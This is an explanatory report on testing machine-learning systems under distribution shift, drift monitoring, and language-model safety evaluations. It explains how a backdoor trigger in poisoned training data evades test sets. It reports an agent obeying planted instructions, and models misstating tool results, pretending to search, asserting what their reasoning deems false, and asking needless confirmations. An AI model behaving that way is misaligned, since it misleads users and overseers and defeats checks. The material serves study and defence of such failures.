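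### The Epic sepsis models

External validation means testing a model on data from somewhere other than where its developers built it. One of the best-known cases involves a model that Epic Systems released in 2018 to warn staff which patients were at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's health-record software. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic had built the model from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

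*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6 on the model's scale, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

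Different patients are only part of the explanation. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that measure by detecting cases doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but the two sides defined sepsis differently. The fall from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 therefore reflects changes in both hospital and ground truth, and the study can't separate their effects. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations with AUCs from 0.47,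 slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. The company reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems after each had started using its own tuned copy.

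| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis whom it flags | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

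This time the developer's AUC was a good guide to performance at the four sites, and two of them did better than Epic had reported. But all four had fine-tuned the model on local patients, which brought P closer to Q, so the study can't show how the model would perform without local fine-tuning.

The AUC also leaves out much of what a hospital needs to know. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than expected. Some of this variation may come from the fine-tuning.

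The usefulness of an alert also depends on how common sepsis is. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. In Oregon, the model caught 60% of cases and wrongly flagged 12% of other patients, so 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. At the same rates, only about 8% of flagged patients at MetroHealth would have had sepsis, which is an example of label shift.

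The last row of the table shows a coverage gap. In a patient's first hour, the model's score is unreliable without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before their blood count was available. In Michigan, 70% of cases remained, so catching 60% of those means catching about 42% of all cases.

Clinicians could see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it was. But sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, so the effect was probably not large.

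### How often researchers test elsewhere

Reinke and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on surgical AI from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading medical imaging conference. They checked whether each paper tested its model on out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a different distribution than the training data.

| Tested on out-of-distribution data? | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Yes | 19.6% |
| No | 54.4% |
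| Unclear | 26.1% |

The question was fairly easy to satisfy, because its examples included data from different surgeries as well as data from different centres. Some of the nine papers in the first row may therefore have used data from only one hospital. The test sets were also small, with a median of 22 videos, and only one paper reported confidence intervals.

Many conference papers present a new method and don't propose to use it on patients yet, so the lack of an outside test isn't always a fault. But it means surgeons can't use most of these scores to judge how a model would work in their own hospital.

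In a shorter review of 89 papers from the 2025 meeting, Reinke and colleagues left out the question about out-of-distribution data and found no general improvement on the points they did cover. The median test set shrank to ten videos, and the share of papers that clearly reported an untouched test set fell from 47% to 22%. One person did this second review, so small differences between the years are less reliable.

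The researchers also broke down the results of seven algorithms that outline surgical instruments. In frames where instruments crossed, the median overlap score was 0.34 lower than across all frames, and one algorithm's score was 0.52 lower. Only 12% of frames showed crossed instruments, so the overall score largely hid the problem. The researchers could find it because someone had recorded which frames these were.

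### Hidden stratification

Often nobody has recorded the condition that matters. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses "hidden stratification" for data with unrecognised subgroups, on which a model may do badly while its average performance stays good.

Their main example is a model that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays. One is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain, and then labelled the test images by whether they showed one.

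| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Positive results that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

The overall AUC was 0.87, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. The model had probably learned to recognise drains as well as collapsed lungs. Recognising drains raises its score, but patients with drains are already being treated, and the patients who most need a diagnosis are those without one. The exact size of the gap in AUC between the two groups is a little uncertain. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same negative X-rays, the overall AUC should have been the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, which is about 0.91 rather than 0.87.

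A second model found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, where a doctor is most likely to want help. The test included just 38 subtle fractures, so the model missed about four.

Developers can label subgroups in advance, but only the ones they think of. They can also have an expert look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, or use a program to group similar images and compare the groups' error rates. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried such a program on the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On X-rays of bones and joints, the program barely separated the known subgroups.

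Finding hidden subgroups is still difficult. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always match the information developers have about their images. For example, a model may do worse because of how a machine took the X-ray, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clinical records may not mention this. Grouping images by the model's internal description of them may not help either, because training encourages a model to ignore such details. The lorry fleet's developers could easily label day and night, but they might not think to record which cameras had dirty lenses.

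### Rebuilt test sets

Developers have better reason to trust test scores when they use them to compare models. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by taking new images from the original sources and following the original labelling instructions. They then tested models from about a decade of research on the new sets.

| Collection and model | Original accuracy | Accuracy on rebuilt test | Original rank | New rank |
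|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model was still the best, although its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

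To explain the falls, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two test errors into three parts. If P is the distribution behind the original test and P′ the one behind the rebuilt test, then

*original test error − new test error = (original test error − true error on P) + (true error on P − true error on P′) + (true error on P′ − new test error)*

The last part is chance, which could account for only a point or so on ImageNet. The first part also seems small, because each extra point of accuracy on the original test came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If researchers had tuned their models to the original test images over the years, newer models should have lost more of their advantage on the new images. The middle part, a difference between P and P′, must then explain most of the drop. The new images were apparently slightly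 harder, since the researchers could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest ones.

This is rather discouraging for anyone who wants to predict an error rate, because the researchers had tried hard to make the tests the same. The shift would probably be larger for a fleet that moves to different roads. But the original tests were still a good way to choose a model.

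Miller and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in larger shifts, comparing how accurate each of more than 3,000 models was on familiar data and on shifted data. They stretched the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, where small gains are harder to make. On this scale, the results often fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

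| Familiar data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, in the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

Similarly, language models that do better on familiar text tend to do better on unfamiliar text. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats this tendency as so well established that it removes its effect before looking for others.

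### When the best model elsewhere is a different one

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. One task was to decide whether a small piece of tissue contained a tumour. Among models that were about 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals stained and photographed their slides differently. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs didn't remove the variation, so a good score at the familiar hospitals was little help in choosing a model for the new one.

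*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated* (2022) discusses a large study by Wenzel and colleagues, which found a linear relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on only some datasets. On others, one accuracy varied while the other hardly changed, or there was no clear trend.

A strong overall trend can also hide the opposite trend in part of the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for examples that models with high accuracy on familiar data tended to get wrong. They found groups of examples, sometimes more than half of the shifted test set, on which models that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate. Jarvis writes in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best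 model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. For example, chest X-ray models with better overall results did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

The search looks for examples on which good models fail, so it would probably find a few in any dataset. Salaudeen and colleagues addressed this partly by separating out examples that were hard to classify, and the groups they found shared recognisable features. Still, a hospital couldn't have identified these groups from its original test, because finding them requires correct answers for the new data.

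The likely cause is a shortcut, a pattern that helps on familiar data but misleads elsewhere. If most 50 km/h signs in the reference images stand in front of buildings, a model that reads road signs can improve its score by using the buildings as a cue. Relying more on this cue will make it worse at recognising a 50 km/h sign beside a field.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives mathematically the conditions under which a shift will expose such shortcuts, and shows that the straight-line relation disappears when they hold. Most of the leading shift benchmarks it examined don't meet these conditions, so the strong correlations may partly reflect which datasets researchers chose. The benchmarks may still be a fair guide if, for example, a fleet's move to new roads changes the lighting but the shortcuts still work. But developers seldom know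 which shortcuts their model has learned or which ones will fail.

### Choosing a model and predicting its error rate

Even without shortcuts, an unrepresentative test can favour the wrong model if the candidates have different strengths. Suppose the fleet's developers are considering a second road-sign reader that is better by day and worse at night. Of the fleet's images without snow, 60% come from day driving and 40% from night driving.

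| System | Error by day | Error at night | Error on reference images | Error on the road without snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reader | 2% | 20% | 2.90% | 9.2% |
| Second reader | 1% | 30% | 2.45% | 12.6% |

The second reader has a lower error rate than the current reader on the reference images but a higher one on the road. If its error rate had been lower both by day and at night, it would have done better overall whatever the proportions of day and night images. Developers should therefore compare candidates within each stratum before relying on an overall ranking. This protects against wrong proportions, but not against snow or a hidden stratum within the night images.

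The straight lines that Recht and Miller and their colleagues found could in principle predict a system's error rate on shifted data from its score on familiar data, but each shift has its own line. The researchers fitted theirs using correct answers for the new data, and a developer who has such answers can usually measure the error rate directly.

The sepsis models show the same contrast. The second version beat the first at all four health systems, so a hospital could reasonably have chosen it based on results from elsewhere. But the share of flagged patients who had sepsis was twice as high in Oregon as in Michigan, so a hospital planning how many nurses it needed to respond to alerts would have had to measure that share itself.

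Bad results can be more informative than good ones. If a road-sign reader misread 20% of signs in daytime tests, its error rate on the fleet's roads would be at least 11.4%, because 57% of the fleet's images are taken by day. The developers could reject it without testing it at night or in snow, provided their daytime photographs were no harder to read than those taken by the lorries.

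## Continuous testing and drift monitoring

After choosing a road-sign reader, the fleet's developers test each new version before release, repeat the test every month, and monitor the images that come in from the lorries.

| Check | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Regression gate | A new version and the approved version, on the same reference images | Faults on inputs that the reference images lack |
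| Scheduled re-test | This month's score and the score at approval, on the same reference images | Changes on the road |
| Drift monitor | Recent operational inputs or outputs and a baseline | Whether a change causes errors |

### Regression gates

A regression gate is a test that every new version must pass before it replaces the old one. The fleet's gate blocks a release if the error rate on the 1,000 reference images has risen by more than one percentage point.

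Suppose a new version is as good as the old one by day but misreads 30% of signs at night instead of 20%. On the 50 night images it makes 15 mistakes instead of 10, so its overall error rate rises from 2.9% to 3.4% and it passes. On the road, where 38% of images come from night driving, the same change raises the error rate by 3.8 percentage points.

Pandey (2026), in *Your ML model passed every test*, recommends holding a release if the results for any important stratum get worse. This is hard to judge when strata are small. If the new version misreads five night images that the old one read correctly, and corrects none of the old one's errors, that could still be luck, because five changes between equally good versions would all go the same way about 6% of the time.

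Pandey also recommends a canary release, in which the new version first handles a small share of live traffic. This tests the version on inputs from Q, though engineers still need a way to check whether its answers are right.

A gate that compares each version only with the one before can let small losses build up. If the gate allows each release to lose half a point, ten releases can lose five points without any of them failing. Also comparing each version with the first approved one prevents this.

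### Scheduled re-tests and drift monitors

If nobody has changed the system, a re-test on the same images should give the same score. A different score means something has changed, such as a software library or the program that resizes the images. If an outside supplier runs the model, the supplier may have replaced it.

The retailer Target uses a supplier's language model to score product recommendations, search results and offers for relevance, as Nesen, Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe in *MOSS*. The supplier could change the model without notice, so the design includes periodically re-scoring a fixed set of examples. For the lorry fleet, the same kind of re-test would detect a faulty software update but not the first snowfall, because the reference images are the same in January as in June.

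A drift monitor does use new images. It might compare their brightness, or the share that the system reads as stop signs, with the baseline. But neither statistic would reveal a concept shift such as a cut in the national speed limit.

### What 3,000 successes prove

Suppose a later version reads 3,000 test images without a mistake. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The developers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, provided the images are independent and representative of the operational inputs.

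If 5% of operational inputs are of an untested kind, the system could fail on all of them. The overall failure rate could then be as high as

*0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%*

More tests of the same kind hardly help:

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit for the tested kinds | Upper limit overall |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5.001% |

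Repeating the test with new images of the kinds already covered reduces random error but doesn't close the coverage gap. Running the original 3,000 images ten times wouldn't reduce even random error, because an unchanged system would normally give the same answers each time. If the developers instead added 300 images of the untested kind, and the system read them all correctly, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to about 1% for that kind and roughly 0.15% overall.

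Reusing a test set to choose between versions of a model can also make the chosen version look better than it is. Suppose the developers try 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 2.9% on images like the reference ones, and keep the one that scores best. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best will probably make only about 19 on the 1,000 reference images, an apparent gain of one percentage point that wouldn't last on new images. Versions of one model usually share many mistakes, so the real effect should be smaller, and Recht and colleagues found little sign of it in ImageNet after years of reuse.

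The risk is greater for a list of known problem cases. Pandey suggests adding a case after every incident, which is a good way to stop old faults from returning. But once engineers have fixed the system for those cases, its score on them no longer indicates how it handles new ones. Developers can keep a second test set for occasional use and regularly replace some of its images with newly labelled ones from the lorries.

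### Why a backdoored model passes

Suppose an attacker adds photographs of 50 km/h signs to the training data. Each sign has a small pattern stuck on it, and each photograph is labelled "100 km/h". Training adjusts the model to fit all the labels, so it learns to read ordinary signs correctly and to answer "100" when the pattern is present. None of the test images has the pattern, so the backdoored model can score as well as a clean one. It will also pass every later gate and re-test that uses those images.

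Developers are unlikely to find the pattern by guessing. A 5 × 5 square of black or white pixels can have about 34 million patterns, without counting other colours or positions, although a model may also respond to similar patterns.

The attacker chose a pattern that the reference data doesn't cover, and also decides how often it appears in operation. It may not appear until someone puts stickers on signs along one road. A drift monitor would probably miss that too, because a few altered signs among a million images a day barely change any average.

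### Fixed and rolling baselines

A drift monitor can compare each month's images with a fixed baseline, such as the first month, or with a rolling one, such as the month before. Suppose engineers sample 1,000 images a month, and the share of night images starts at 5% and rises by one point a month. The monitor raises an alarm when the share differs from the baseline by more than three standard errors, where

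*standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/1,000 + p₂(1 − p₂)/1,000)*

and *p₁* and *p₂* are the two months' shares. These are the expected differences:

| Months after the first | Night share | Difference from previous month | Difference from first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1.0 standard errors | 1.0 standard errors |
| 2 | 7% | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.8 | 3.5 |

With the fixed baseline, the expected difference crosses the alarm line in month four. The chance of an alarm with the rolling baseline is about 2% or less in any month, so the monitor would probably raise no alarm for nearly three years while the night share rose to 38%.

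A fixed baseline has the opposite problem if it never matched operations. If the engineers compared the original reference images, 5% of which were night scenes, with images from a fleet where 38% already were, the difference would be almost 20 standard errors. The alarm would go off every month, and people would soon ignore it.

Even a much smaller mismatch can cause false alarms. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested a monitor that counted the inputs on which a safety classifier had low confidence. These made up 6.1% of the baseline and 7.3% of live traffic, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 90 runs without drift. It added up evidence over time, so a small constant difference eventually reached the alarm threshold. All the runs came from one data stream, so they are repeated tests of a single mismatch. With a stricter false-alarm limit and a threshold calibrated on drift-free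 data, false alarms fell to 8 of 90 runs.

*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, reports that engineers silenced alerts because too many were false, which could hide real falls in performance. Large systems can produce many false alerts even with a good baseline. In a case study at Instagram, *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) used rolling seven-day statistics for datasets with at least 20,000 features each. If every feature had its own three-standard-error alarm, chance alone would set off about 54 a day.

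Target combines several baselines. Every four hours, its monitor compares the latest scores with the past seven days, and the past seven days with the past 30. A fixed calibration set provides a check on the scoring model. The share of badly scored recommendations could still rise by half a point a day, or 15 points in a month, without a drift alarm. The seven-day average would be only about six points above the 30-day average, and the monitor issues a warning at ten. Re-scoring the calibration set wouldn't reveal the rise, because it tests the scoring model and not the recommendations, though staff who review individual low scores might notice.

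The monitoring still led staff to two real defects in just over six months, one of which had put an adult horror novel among the recommendations for a children's book. Nesen and colleagues have not yet measured how quickly the drift alarms respond or how often they are false.

### How often monitors are right

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured false alarms by simulating 30 days of monitoring in which each day's inputs came from the baseline itself. One of the five monitors used the population stability index with ten bands. This common measure compares the share of inputs in each band with the share in the baseline.

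| Inputs per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

With 50 inputs, each band holds only about five, so the shares vary a lot by chance. Another standard method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 on average and detected the strongest drift on up to 90% of days. Singh also reports that a correction for testing many features at once greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show the same number with and without it.

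Singh's drift affected a single feature, age. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, used more realistic shifts, all of which had made a model worse. The table shows how often four of the eight monitors they compared raised an alarm after 50 inputs, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Monitor | Heart patients at other hospitals | Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | Tissue slides from other hospitals |
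|---|---|---|---|
| D3M (their own) | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Classifier that tries to tell old data from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD-D, a test for differences in the data | 27% | 5% | 69% |

On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, five of the eight monitors raised an alarm 4% to 12% of the time, about the rate expected from false alarms alone. D3M and Detectron did better because they measure how much alternative versions of a model disagree about the new inputs, which is closer to measuring error. D3M also gave few false alarms on hospital records that had changed over the years without making the model much worse. But its results on the heart patients varied widely between runs.

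Monitors can also detect changes that do no harm. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) applied 30 kinds of change, such as blur and lower contrast, to chest X-rays read by two models. A monitor of the models' internal description of each image raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of their outputs in 52%. Each gave one or two false alarms in 30 windows of unchanged images. When the researchers altered the internal descriptions without changing any output, the first monitor raised an alarm in all six tests and the second in none.

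The best signal for predicting harm depended on how the researchers measured harm, so the output monitor isn't necessarily better overall. The changes they tested were also artificial, and neither model met the quality standard they had set in advance. Even so, an alarm from the internal monitor clearly didn't mean the model was making more mistakes.

The length of the period compared also matters. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicted deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The study found no shift when it treated the COVID-19 pandemic as one period, but a 14-day moving window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

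Alarm thresholds may not transfer between groups of patients. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a monitor of differences in error rates between patient groups. It detected 40 of 48 shifts but gave 27 false alarms, and the misses mostly came from different simulated populations than the false alarms. All the data was synthetic, which weakens this evidence.

### Tracking the error itself

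If engineers can label some operational inputs, they can monitor the error rate directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, raise an alarm when

*lower bound on the operational error > upper bound on the reference error + tolerance*

For the road-sign reader, the upper bound on the reference error is about 4%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm goes off once the engineers can be confident that the error rate on the road is above 5%. The true rate is at least 8.7%, so several hundred randomly chosen images from the lorries would probably be enough to trigger it. The method works despite the lack of snow in the reference images because the labelled sample from the lorries includes snow.

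An ordinary confidence interval is unsuitable for continuous monitoring because it allows a chance of error each time someone checks it. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, an ordinary bound with a 10% error limit soon exceeded that limit under repeated checking. Their own bounds hold at all times at once, so they can cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The tolerance also prevents alarms about harmless changes. When Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways, the only distortion that consistently caused a serious loss of accuracy was moving the digits, although this may look like the mildest one to a person.

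When conditions keep changing, the method tracks the average error since monitoring began, which can delay an alarm. If the system misread 3% of signs for a year and then 15%, the average would take about two and a half months to pass 5%. Engineers can instead start a new test at regular intervals, but then they can only limit how often false alarms occur. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method for detecting changes and shows that smaller rises in error take longer to detect.

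*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect harmful shifts with fewer true labels. A second model labels extra inputs, and a few true labels correct for its mistakes. In their experiments, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs.

| Task | Error passes the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with both |
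|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Questions for a language model | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

With the extra inputs, the alarm came 30 to 40 steps earlier, but most of the delay remained. A monitor without true labels raised no alarm during the photograph test. On the language-model task, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target.

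The monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) tracks whether a model's stated probabilities match what happens, and it may raise an alarm even when those probabilities become more accurate.

### Late and selective labels

Methods that track error cannot detect a mistake before its label arrives. The Toronto model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days, so hospitals had to wait two weeks to confirm some of its mistakes. Subasri and colleagues therefore monitored the input data.

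Labels that arrive early can also be unrepresentative. A hospital learns of a death on the day it happens but has to wait the full 14 days to confirm that a patient survived. If engineers used every available label, the recent labelled cases would include too many deaths. They should use only predictions at least 14 days old.

A more serious problem arises when people label only the cases that a system has flagged. Suppose the road-sign reader flags uncertain readings for an engineer to check, and then becomes worse on the images it doesn't flag:

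| Images | Number | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 30% | 30% |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 4% | 8% |
| All | 100,000 | 6.6% | 10.2% |

The engineers' labels show no change, although the overall error rate has risen by more than half. If the engineers also labelled 500 randomly chosen unflagged images, they could expect to find about 40 mistakes, up from about 20.

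Target's check of its special offers had this limitation. Reviewers confirmed 94 of the 113 problems the monitor flagged, which shows that most of its alerts were correct but not how many problems it missed. For product recommendations, where people labelled both flagged and unflagged cases, the monitor caught only 58% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 12% of the good ones. If it did equally well on offers, it would have missed about 67 problems alongside the 94 it found.

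Hospitals could have no radiologists' labels for normal chest X-rays if AI systems report them without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* examines this proposal for the United Kingdom. The usual audits would no longer be possible for these images because they compare radiologists' reports. The paper suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. They would have to read about 3,000 and find no mistakes to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the AI's normal reports is wrong.

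## Language-model safety tests compared with real traffic

Before a company releases a language model, it tests how often the model gives harmful or dishonest replies. Most of these tests deliberately use inputs that differ from ordinary use. A company that already runs a chatbot has records of what people type into it, so it can measure how much this difference matters.

### What stress tests are for

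OpenAI builds one set of safety stress tests around real conversations that its existing models handled badly. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic.

Testers work this way mainly because a random sample of conversations, like a random sample of road images, would probably miss rare but serious failures. They can instead write hundreds of requests that might provoke such failures.

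Stress tests are also useful for comparing models. In one test of GPT-6 Astra, an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) came across a message board with instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra followed them in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% doesn't measure how often Sol misbehaves in ordinary work, but the two models' rates can still be usefully compared.

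Failure rates on difficult prompts don't even reliably show which failures are most common in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study OpenAI published in June 2026, give both figures for GPT-5.4:

| Type of reply | Failures on difficult prompts | Occurrences in traffic, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
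| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |

The model failed more than twice as often on the violence prompts as on the sexual ones, but in traffic the sexual failures were eight times as common as the violent ones. The rate in traffic also depends on how often people make each kind of request, which can't be learned from the difficult prompts. Reweighting can't easily correct for this, because OpenAI chose prompts that had caused failures rather than sampling them with known probabilities.

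### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues tested an alternative called Deployment Simulation. It works like running a new road-sign reader on last month's images from the lorries instead of on the 1,000 reference images:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
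4. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
5. Have a grader, which is another language model, count each known kind. Its share of the replies is the forecast.
6. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

P is then the distribution of conversations with the old model, and Q is the distribution of conversations with the new one. The graders' mistakes also affect the measured rates.

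The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hate and false claims of having finished a task.

The sample left out a lot of traffic:

- users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT setting for conversations that people don't want to keep
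- OpenAI's own employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- software that other companies build on OpenAI's models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with attached files

The forecasts therefore apply only to the remaining ChatGPT conversations. They do not cover a user who uploads a contract and asks for a summary, or a business that runs its own customer-service bot on the same model.

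### How the forecasts turned out

Williams and colleagues first checked whether the simulation could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with the difficult-prompt tests on types of disallowed content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. There were 13 such changes over three releases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%).

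Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had failed any prompt on that topic, so the tests couldn't predict a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 out of 10. The simulation still does better, but with so few cases the size of its advantage is uncertain.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of 1.5×, which means that a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might produce a forecast of 15 or 6.7. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

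| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast that the rate of calculator hacking would fall by 85% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of three.

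The researchers had planned to test the simulation against that simple assumption across all 20 categories. If a forecast is *p* and graders flag *K* of *N* real replies, the score is

*−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N*

and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study doesn't support the claim that it beats assuming no change. Many rates had barely moved, which makes "no change" hard to beat. Measured by the size of the error, the simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9.

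The average also gives most weight to common behaviours. It would have favoured the simulation if the result for facts that the model's reasoning treated as untrue were excluded, but dropping the worst result afterwards is hardly a fair test. The forecast of a tripling in misstated tool results would still have been valuable to a developer deciding on a release, but nobody could have known in advance to trust it and distrust the forecast for calculator hacking.

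The forecasts were also made partly after release. Williams and colleagues registered a set on 6 March 2026, improved their software after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered a new set on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors that had favoured the simulation. The simulation still had a better average score than the difficult prompts, but they don't treat this as confirmation because they had seen the outcomes by then.

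The audit for new misbehaviour has succeeded only once so far, in a retrospective test. The researchers found that auditing a simulation of GPT-5.1 before its release would have revealed calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model.

### Unrepresentative conversations and an unfaithful environment

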